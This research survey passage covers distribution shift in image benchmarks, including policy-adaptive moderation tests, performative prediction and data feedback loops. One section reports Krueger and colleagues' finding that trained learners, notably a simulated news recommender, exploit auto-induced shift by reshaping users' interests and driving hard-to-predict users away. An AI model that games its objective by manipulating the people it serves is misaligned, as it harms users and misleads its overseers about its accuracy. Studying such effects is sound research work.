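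In hospitals, these revisions seldom happen alone. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* that imaging protocols, annotation practices and disease frequencies can all change at once. A gradual loss of accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the labelling rule has changed until someone regrades old images.

### One picture under several content policies

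Content moderation rules change more often than those in medicine, and different rules apply at the same time. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) tests Google's image filter on pictures from an existing dataset, UnsafeBench, relabelled under Google's own policies. Far fewer of the pictures counted as violations after relabelling.

Two newer benchmarks make the policy part of the test. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to edit unsafe pictures into safe versions, and people labelled the 62 pairs under five policies. The most permissive policy allows every picture, and the strictest forbids 59% of them. A classifier that ignores the policy gives each picture the same label under both, so its two error rates must add up to at least 59%.

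Piao and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on one policy at a time. Training on the permissive policy produced a model that labeled every picture safe. It scored 100% under that policy and 0 under the other four. The zeros exaggerate the failure, because they are F1 scores for unsafe pictures, and a model that never labels a picture unsafe always gets 0. Training on the strictest policy raised the F1 score under that policy from 70 to 84 but lowered accuracy under the permissive policy from 47% to 41%.

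*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a larger test, PolicyShiftBench, with 2,000 questions about 265 pictures. Each of its 28 policies combines a risk, such as nudity or private data, with a setting, such as a family site or medical education. Three models recorded facts about each picture, and fixed rules turned the majority answers into "pass" or "block". All but three of the pictures are labelled "pass" in at least one question and "block" in at least one other.

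The main score uses pairs of questions in which the picture is the same but the policy reverses the answer. A model earns credit only if it gets both right. A model that ignores the policy gets exactly one right in each pair, so it scores 0. Tossing a coin for each answer would score 25%.

| Model | Accuracy on all questions | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 51.4% | 1.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.3% | 18.8% |
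| GPT-5.4 | 67.8% | 45.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 74.2% | 50.6% |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 78.1% | 72.1% |
| People | 89.0% | – |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below chance, which suggests that it mostly gave the same answer under both policies. Llama Guard 4, a specialized filter, almost always did. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on pairs of this kind. Its accuracy was 86.3% under policies like those it had trained on and 69.9% under new ones. The new policies don't seem to be inherently harder, since GPT-5.4 and Gemini both did better on them. Newer versions of the general models have since come out.

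### Do any image benchmarks change the labelling rule?

None of the five main benchmarks is designed to test a change in how images should be labelled, although some may contain small, unintended differences in labelling. A benchmark that orders its images by date is the most likely to include such a change by design.

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *The CLEAR Benchmark*, sorted 7.8 million Flickr pictures from 2004 to 2014 into 11 periods. They chose ten classes whose appearance changes, such as computers, cameras and dresses, and added a background class. In each period, CLIP selected the 0.1% of pictures that best matched each class, and at least three workers checked every picture. The same model and the same kind of check determined the labels for every year, so the labeling rule stays fixed while the images change. Lin and colleagues note that people came to use "camera" for phones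 as well. Their procedure can't capture that change in usage, and may hide it by discarding pictures that match several classes. A version with 100 classes is still in use, for example in *To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026), with one task per year.

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, collected data sets in which accuracy falls over time. Two consist of images:

| Data | Training period | Test period | Accuracy, training period | Accuracy, test period |
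|---|---|---|---|---|
| School portraits, labelled by gender | 1930–1969 | 1970–2013 | 98.0% | 79.5% |
| Satellite images (FMoW) | 2002–2015 | 2016–2017 | 58.1% | 54.1% |

Accuracy falls sharply on the portraits, but the correct label for each portrait stayed the same. Hairstyles and clothes changed, so a network that relied on them would have learned an association with the label that later weakened. When the input is the whole image, this is covariate shift, as with the cows and camels. FMoW keeps the same 62 land-use categories throughout, and the mixed training in WILDS had already given little sign of widespread changes in labels.

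Wild-Time's clearest case of concept drift comes from a text task, predicting a research paper's category from its title. Yao and colleagues note that the category implied by "neural network attack" shifted from computer security towards machine learning.

Relabelled data sets come closer, because they have two sets of labels for the same pictures. In most of them, including the corrected versions of ImageNet, the new labels are meant to replace the old ones, not to represent a later period. *Continual Learning with Evolving Class Ontologies* (2022) does simulate change over time, with each period splitting old classes into finer ones, such as "dog" into breeds. *CLEO* (2024) studies similar splits in street scenes. This change is mild, because a poodle is still a dog. A classifier that names the breed can be right under both schemes once a program maps breeds back to "dog", so $\delta$ is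 0 for the coarse labels. The 2022 paper found that spending the annotation budget on new pictures with fine labels works far better than relabelling old ones.

*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) creates real concept drift by swapping class names while keeping the images the same. For gradual drift, each image gets its new label with probability $\alpha_t$ and otherwise keeps its old one. When $\alpha_t$ reaches 0.5, labels in the swapped classes are random, so even a classifier with full knowledge of the procedure gets half of those images wrong. Actual label revisions, by contrast, usually move the boundary between neighbouring classes and leave clear cases alone.

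| Test | Do the images change? | Does the rule change? | Is there an order in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEAR | Yes | No | Yes, real dates |
| Wild-Time portraits | Yes | No | Yes, real dates |
| FMoW | Yes | Little sign of it | Yes, real dates |
| Finer classes | Yes | Classes split | Yes, simulated |
| Swapped class names | No | Yes, artificially | Yes, simulated |
| Piao and colleagues' five policies | No | Yes | No |
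| PolicyShiftBench | No | Yes | No |

The two policy benchmarks therefore do test a change in the correct label, using identical pictures and realistic rules. But every question states the current rule, so they test whether a model can follow a rule, not whether it can notice that the rule has changed or learn the new one from examples. None of the seven tests combines a real revision of known date with a limited supply of new labels.

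### Why WILDS leaves out abrupt revisions

The criteria for including datasets in WILDS tend to exclude concept drift. Koh and colleagues worried that a benchmark might not give models "sufficient leverage" to learn to handle an abrupt change, such as one in a clinical procedure.

Suppose a hospital might either keep its old grades or adopt new ones that differ on 10% of slides. If the training data and the new slides are the same in both cases, each method produces the same classifier in both, and by the limit for two rules its average error across them is at least 5%. A method could score well under the new grades only by scoring badly under the old ones, so a ranking of methods on such a test would reward lucky guesses about what the hospital would decide.

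A benchmark can avoid this problem by providing some information about the change. Hospitals, for example, usually announce new criteria, and someone labels at least a few cases under them.

### A test with dated rules and a few new labels

Archived prostate slides would suit such a test. The same pathologists could grade several thousand slides under both the 2005 and the 2014 criteria, without seeing their earlier grades. The organizers would assign the slides to weeks at random, which keeps $p(x)$ fixed. On a chosen date, they would switch from one set of grades to the other. Each week the model would make its predictions before receiving any labels for that week, much as Lin and colleagues train on one period and test on the next.

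The organizers could test which information helps by running the same stream four times: with no information about the change, with the text of the new criteria, with a few newly graded slides each week, and with both the text and the slides. The first run is a baseline that, by the argument above, no method can reliably beat.

A useful score would be recovery time, the number of new labels a model needs before its error is within, say, one percentage point of that of a model trained fully on the new grades. Suppose that $\delta$ is 10%, that a fully retrained model has an error of 5%, and that the old model makes the same mistakes on slides whose grade didn't change. The old model's error then rises from 5% to 15%. At 1,000 slides a week, each week the old model stays in use adds about 100 mistakes. The test should also report errors on unchanged slides separately, because a model that learns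 the new boundary may start to misclassify slides it used to get right.

A few labels can be enough to detect a large change. If pathologists regrade slides under a new rule that changes 10% of the grades, 29 slides give a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. If the rule changes 0.5%, they need 598 slides for the same chance. Both figures assume that pathologists never contradict themselves, but the regrading studies show that they do, so a real test would need more slides and a comparison group regraded under the old rule.

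Comparing whole data sets is less sensitive to label changes than regrading the same cases. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) altered labels in a table of 137.5 million rows from an online shop. Even their two best statistical tests could not reliably detect the change when it affected only 0.29% to 0.57% of the labels.

The organizers would also need streams in which the rule stays the same but something else changes. For example, a program that is right on 90% of positive pictures and 70% of negative ones has an accuracy of 80% when the classes are equally common and 71% when 5% of pictures are positive. A monitor that tracks only accuracy could therefore raise an alarm even though the rule hasn't changed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* addresses this problem by monitoring quantities that don't depend on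 class frequencies.

A version built from moderation data would be cheaper because Song and colleagues compute labels from recorded facts about each picture, so a revised policy needs a new rule but no new annotation. The organizers could put policies in order, change one at a time and withhold the policy text in some runs. PolicyShiftGuard's 16-point gap between familiar and new policies suggests that the text of a rule won't always be enough, and such a test would show how many labelled examples are needed to close the gap.

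## Data that change because of the classifier

A classifier in use can change the data it receives. If a website starts blocking certain pictures automatically, some people will edit their pictures until they pass the filter, which then has to classify pictures that nobody would have made without it.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give a general account of this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction*. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A performative shift is a change in the data caused by a deployed model's predictions.

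### Stable and optimal models

Let $\theta$ stand for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Standard theory assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with $D(\theta)$, the joint distribution of inputs and labels that results from using model $\theta$. If $\ell(z;\theta)$ is the model's loss on a labelled example $z=(x,y)$, its performative risk is

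$$PR(\theta) = E_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

The model appears twice, because it makes the predictions and also shapes the data. There are therefore two ways to define a good model:

- A stable model $\theta_S$ has the lowest loss of all models on the data that $\theta_S$ itself produces, so $\theta_S = \arg\min_\theta E_{z\sim D(\theta_S)}[\ell(z;\theta)]$. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
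- An optimal model $\theta_O$ has the lowest performative risk, so $\theta_O = \arg\min_\theta PR(\theta)$. No other model would do better on the data that it would produce.

The usual response to changing data is to retrain the model, deploy it and repeat. Suppose a model makes a single prediction $\theta$ for everyone, and the mean outcome is $1+0.5\theta$. With squared error as the loss, the best prediction for a given set of data is their mean, so each round of retraining gives

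$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5\,\theta_t$$

Starting from 0, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, with the distance to 2 halving each time. When the prediction is 2, the mean outcome is also 2, so the model is stable.

If the coefficient is 1 instead of 0.5, retraining from 0 gives 1, 2, 3 and so on, and no stable model exists. If it is 1.5, a stable model exists at −2, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 2.5 and 4.75, which move further and further from −2. If it is −1, the predictions alternate between 1 and 0, because predicting 1 makes the outcome 0 and predicting 0 makes it 1.

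Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version. Retraining converges to a unique stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is an upper bound on how far the data distribution moves, in transport distance, when the parameters change by one unit. $\gamma$ is a lower bound on how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and $\beta$ is an upper bound on how fast its slope changes with the data and the parameters. For squared error in the example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is $\varepsilon<1$.

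This guarantee doesn't carry over directly to image classifiers, because a neural network's loss usually isn't convex in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) assumes that the data depend on the model's predictions instead of its parameters. This assumption suits a picture filter better, since uploaders react to what the filter blocks, and two networks with different weights can block the same pictures.

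A stable model need not be optimal. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin. A feature $x$ is 1 or −1, and the model predicts heads with probability $\frac12+\theta x$. The true probability is $\frac12+\mu x+\varepsilon\theta x$, so a bolder prediction makes the coin more biased. Under squared error, the stable model is $\mu/(1-\varepsilon)$ and the optimal one is $\mu/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\mu=0.2$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, this gives:

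| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted chance of heads at $x=1$ | Actual chance | Loss on the stable model's data | Loss on its own data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.179 | 0.179 |
| Optimal | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.197 | 0.170 |

The optimal model overstates the chance of heads, yet has the lower loss in use because it makes the coin easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, call this steering, as opposed to learning. If $\phi$ is the model now in use, the risk of a new model $\theta$ splits into

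$$PR(\theta) = R(\theta,D(\phi)) + \big[R(\theta,D(\theta)) - R(\theta,D(\phi))\big]$$

where $R(\theta,D)$ is the expected loss of $\theta$ on data from $D$. The first term measures how well the new model fits current data, and the bracket measures what it gains or loses by changing them. For the optimal coin model, the terms are 0.197 and −0.027.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when the data react weakly to the model and the loss is well behaved. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that, in general, a stable model can be far from optimal.

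Neither kind of model is necessarily good for the people it makes predictions about. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate prediction is always possible, however the predictions affect the data, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, the bank's forecast could be accurate because the interest rate the bank set pushed the customer into default.

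### Four ways to change the data

A classifier can affect its data by influencing the people who supply the pictures, the choice of cases to label, or the people who use its answers. Its answers can also affect the data by becoming training labels.

| What happens | $p(x)$ | $p(y)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaders edit pictures to pass a filter | Changes | Same, unless some people give up | Changes where the edit hides the evidence |
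| Predictions decide which cases get a label | Changes in the labelled data | Changes in the labelled data | Same, unless the choice also depends on facts outside the picture |
| Users or doctors change their behaviour | Can change | Can change | Can change, above all if their judgement is the label |
| Predictions become training labels | Same | Can change | Changes |

Uploaders who edit their pictures alter images as ImageNet-C's corruption programs do, but they choose edits to get past the filter, and only some of them have a reason to edit. Suppose 10% of pictures are forbidden, and 1% of both forbidden and permitted pictures have a large sticker that hides the relevant part. The probability that a picture with this sticker is forbidden is then 0.1. If uploaders learn that the sticker defeats the filter and put it on half of the forbidden pictures, the probability rises to 0.05/(0.05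 + 0.009), or about 0.85. This change in probability is concept shift, even though the website's rule has not changed. If the sticker covers only an irrelevant corner, the label can still be determined from the picture, and the change is covariate shift.

Documented cases of photographs changing because of a classifier are hard to find. Perdomo and colleagues point to fraud, where criminals are known to adapt to the detection system. They also simulated loan applicants using 18,357 real credit records. Applicants could change three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look less risky, but these changes did not affect whether they would default. When the bank repeatedly retrained its classifier, the classifier settled within a few rounds if applicants changed their features only slightly, but failed to converge if they changed them a lot.

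### Cases that never get a label

A hospital may use a program to decide which patients need a biopsy, and only the biopsy shows whether there is a tumour. Let $s_\theta(x)$ be the probability that a patient with scan $x$ gets a biopsy under model $\theta$. The labelled data then follow

$$p_{lab}(x,y) \propto p(x,y)\,s_\theta(x)$$

For a given scan, the factor $s_\theta(x)$ is the same for every label, so it cancels and $p_{lab}(y|x)=p(y|x)$. The frequencies of scans and classes still change. If doctors also order biopsies because of symptoms that the scan doesn't show, the factor depends on more than $x$, and $p(y|x)$ can change too.

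Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a tumour, and the program flags 90 of them along with 90 healthy patients. If only flagged patients get a biopsy, half of the labelled scans show a tumour, compared with 10% of all scans. The program also seems to find every tumour, because the ten scans it missed have no label. Retraining can't correct these misses if the missed tumours look different from the others, because scans of such tumours have $s_\theta(x)=0$ and never enter the training data. Biopsies of randomly chosen unflagged patients would help, but 100 biopsies would find only about one of the ten missed tumours.

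Perdomo and colleagues describe a similar problem in crime prediction. Places with a high predicted risk get more patrols, which can deter crime and so change $p(y|x)$. More patrols may also record offences that would otherwise go unnoticed, so the labels could change more than the amount of crime does. The stop-and-frisk records that Koh and colleagues rejected for WILDS are similarly incomplete even without a model, because they show only whether the people police stopped had weapons.

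### Doctors working with a detector

The best evidence about changed behaviour comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Some hospitals use a program that marks possible polyps on the screen. If doctors come to depend on it, they may overlook more polyps when it is off.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of such a loss in only one study, by Budzyń and colleagues. That study measured how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres, working without the program's help, found an adenoma, a kind of polyp that can turn into cancer. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used such a program, and counted the examinations in which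 they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before the program | With it | Without it, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors found more polyps with the program. After it was removed, their rate was still above the starting level, but the difference almost vanished once Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor did each examination. The researchers found no sign of lost skill in either group.

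The two studies partly conflict. The Polish study estimates that the odds of a finding after the program's introduction were 0.69 times the earlier odds, while the Norwegian interval for experienced doctors runs from 0.76 to 1.12. But the studies count different findings, and neither assigned the periods at random. The Polish study compared only the three months before and after, so a change in patients or the season could explain part of the drop. The evidence for a short-term effect on less experienced doctors is therefore better than the evidence for lasting loss of skill.

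The kind of shift depends on what the label records. If later classifiers learn from doctors' reports, a picture of a polyp that the doctor overlooks is labeled "no polyp", so $p(y|x)$ changes when doctors' attention changes. If the label records what is in the picture, $p(y|x)$ stays the same. The distribution of pictures may still change, for example if doctors move the camera differently when they rely on the classifier.

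### Predictions as training labels

In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2022) consider a program that suggests tags for people's photos. Some users accept the tags and post the photos online, where the program's developers later collect them as training data. Each round of collection adds $m$ photos with human labels and $k$ photos with labels from the current model. Taori and Hashimoto assume that the program doesn't affect which photos people take, so $p(x)$ stays fixed while $p(y|x)$ in the training data moves towards the model's answers.

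Suppose you can't tell from some pictures of health workers whether the person is a doctor or a nurse, and two-thirds of these people are nurses. A classifier that always gives the most likely answer labels all of them "nurse". If the classifier labels half of the new pictures, the share labelled "nurse" in the training data rises from 67% towards 83%. A classifier that answered "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time would make more mistakes but leave the share unchanged.

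In general, suppose that training never produces a model whose answers are more than $\delta$ further from the human labels, on some measure of bias, than its training data are. Taori and Hashimoto prove that the bias then never grows beyond

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If $\delta$ is 2 percentage points and one new picture in five has a human label, the limit is 10 points, no matter how many rounds follow. With no new human labels, the formula gives no limit.

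They tested this by repeatedly retraining models. On CIFAR images with unequal class frequencies, the feedback stayed stable, although the models' bias increased somewhat as their accuracy improved. On a task of describing who is doing what in a photograph, the feedback considerably amplified gender bias. They had predicted from the theory that this task might be unstable, because the first model already exaggerated the bias in its training data.

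Developers have also faced this problem outside image classification. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers began watermarking the output of their translation system because they feared it would be trained on its own translations. When models generate pictures instead of tags, and those pictures enter the training data, $p(x)$ changes too.

### Gaining from easier inputs

A classifier's measured accuracy can rise because its users change. Suppose an app recognizes plants with 95% accuracy in clear photos and 60% in dark ones. If 80% of users take clear photos, the rest take dark ones, and everyone sends the same number, its overall accuracy is 88%. If half of the users with dark photos give up on the app, accuracy rises to 91%, though the classifier is the same.

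In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) ask when a training method will exploit changes that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, which they call auto-induced distributional shift. In their main example, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting clicks better, by driving away users who are hard to predict, or by making users' interests more predictable. Driving users away changes the user base (covariate shift), while changing their interests changes what a given user clicks on (concept shift).

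Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden from a learner if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. Ordinary training often hides the incentive to change future data, because each update uses only the current loss. To test this, they built a simple prediction task with two random targets, both with mean 0, so the best current prediction for each is 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one target removes all variation from the other at the next step. If both targets have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 raises the expected squared error by about 0.25 now and lowers it by 1 at the next step.

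Ordinary gradient descent almost never took advantage of this, but population-based training often did. This method trains several learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and then varies settings such as the learning rate. A learner that happens to predict more than 0.5 gets an easier task, scores better and is more likely to be copied. Large populations and frequent copying made the behaviour more common.

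A second test showed the same effect in a game where cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. Learners trained to maximize only the current reward should never have cooperated, but they often did with population-based training, and in three of five runs with Q-learning, a simpler method. Q-learning mostly repeats its last action, so it tends to be cooperating again when the reward from earlier cooperation arrives, and it can wrongly credit that reward to the current action.

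Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news site. Showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users became more or less loyal depending on how much they liked the top article. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but users' interests also changed faster and further, and the user base changed faster. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. The simulation shows that the training method can affect the size of the shift even when the measure of success stays the same. It is not evidence that real news sites behave this way, because the researchers built the users' reactions into it. Population-based training increased the shift only for learners with more than 60% accuracy. For weaker learners, it caused less shift than ordinary training did.

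As a remedy, the team moved learners between copies of the environment, so that any change a learner caused would benefit another learner instead. This worked in the two simple tests but not on the simulated news site.

### The same pictures for every model

A benchmark with $n$ fixed pictures computes the score

$$\hat R(\theta) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell\big((x_i,y_i);\theta\big)$$

In these benchmarks, the model affects the loss but not the pictures $x_i$ or the labels $y_i$. A benchmark score therefore estimates the first term in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's formula, the fit to existing data, and does not measure the effect of deploying the model.

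This can reverse the ranking of two models. On tosses collected under the stable coin model, the stable model has the lower loss, 0.179 against 0.197 for the optimal model. When each model is in use, the optimal model has the lower loss, 0.170 against 0.179. Collecting more tosses under the stable model would only confirm the wrong ranking. The same could happen with two picture filters if the one with the higher test score is easier to evade.

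Koh and colleagues restrict WILDS to settings where "the data distribution is independent of the model", and list recommendation systems, dialogue agents and fraud detection among the cases outside its scope. The other four benchmarks have the same limit. ImageNet-C's programs, for example, corrupt images in ways that do not depend on how the tested network classifies them.

A fixed test set can still measure some effects of feedback. If automatic tags have made a classifier more biased, a test set with independent human labels can reveal the bias. Taori and Hashimoto measured bias against the original human labels for this reason. New pictures from a site that already uses a filter would also show how well other models handle the ways people evade that filter, but not how people would evade those other models.

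Even data on people's reactions can mislead if those people don't represent future users. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) studies what developers can learn about an app's future users from its existing ones when both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, existing users make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite, so the app looks most reliable to its developers when it is least reliable for new users.

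### Tests that respond to a model

ImageNet-A depends on a model, but not on the one being tested. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on them. They removed a picture if either network classified any of ten crops of it correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear and chose clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, this reduced 81,413 pictures to 8,925, then to 1,452 and finally to 80. The finished set has 7,500 pictures.

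If $\phi$ stands for the two filtering networks, ImageNet-A is roughly a sample from $D(\phi)$, and every later model $\theta$ is tested on that same sample. The pictures are hard for other networks too. DenseNet-121, which wasn't used for filtering, got only about 2% right, while people got about 90%. So the set is good evidence of weaknesses that networks share, but it can't show which new pictures a newer model would misclassify. Filtering the pictures again for each model wouldn't give a useful accuracy score, because every model would get almost everything wrong. The share of pictures that survive the filter would be more informative. For dragonflies and ResNet-50, it was 11%.

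Tests with adversarial attacks go further, since the attacker can compute new pixel changes for each network. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, counts such attacks as a form of performative prediction. They represent only one kind of reaction, in which an opponent makes the smallest change that fools the network. People who upload pictures can also make larger changes, such as cropping a picture or covering half of it with a sticker.

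Another approach repeats the data collection as models improve. In each round, annotators look for pictures that the latest model gets wrong, and developers train the next model on a mixture of old and new data. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealized version in which annotators find all of a model's errors. If training can always reach an error rate of $\epsilon$ on the current mixture, a majority vote of the models from three rounds has an error rate of order $\epsilon^2$, provided the initial data are close enough to the target distribution. Beyond three rounds, further progress isn't guaranteed, because new models can forget what earlier ones got right. A more complex design combining several such sequences can reach order $\epsilon^3$.

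Wrong labels make this worse. Suppose a model misclassifies 2% of pictures and 3% of the labels are wrong, independently of each other. About 60% of its apparent errors are then correct answers to mislabelled pictures, so a dataset built from those errors would consist mostly of mislabelled pictures. The setting also differs more deeply from performative shift, because Shirali and colleagues still judge success on one fixed distribution that represents all cases of interest. The model affects which pictures annotators find but doesn't change that distribution.

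Simulators can let the world itself react. Recent work of this kind deals with robots and traffic more than with image classification:

- *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a robot benchmark, includes changes that occur during a task and depend on what has happened so far. Two robots can therefore face different situations under the same rule.
- *Flow-ERD* (2026) describes how a traffic model trained on recorded journeys must later continue from its own predictions. Small errors lead it into situations that the recordings lack, where it makes larger errors.
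- *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) examines tests in which the system helps to generate its own test data. In its simulated case study, 17 of 72 combinations of component and demand pattern failed the initial check, so it recommends declining to draw conclusions where the data don't support them.

Changing the test makes scores harder to compare. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (2026), a survey, suggests keeping dated snapshots alongside test sets that change over time. Another solution is to use a simulator that keeps the function $D(\cdot)$ the same for every model and lets the data differ. In the loan simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, for example, applicants follow the same rule whichever classifier they face.

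For a picture filter, the organizers could start with a fixed pool of pictures and give simulated uploaders a list of permitted edits, a penalty for each edit and a limited number of attempts. Each filter would then be tested on its own set of edited pictures, and people could check whether the edits had changed the correct label. The ranking would depend on the permitted edits and the penalties, so to set these realistically the organizers would need records of how real uploaders respond to a filter. Websites have little reason to publish such records.
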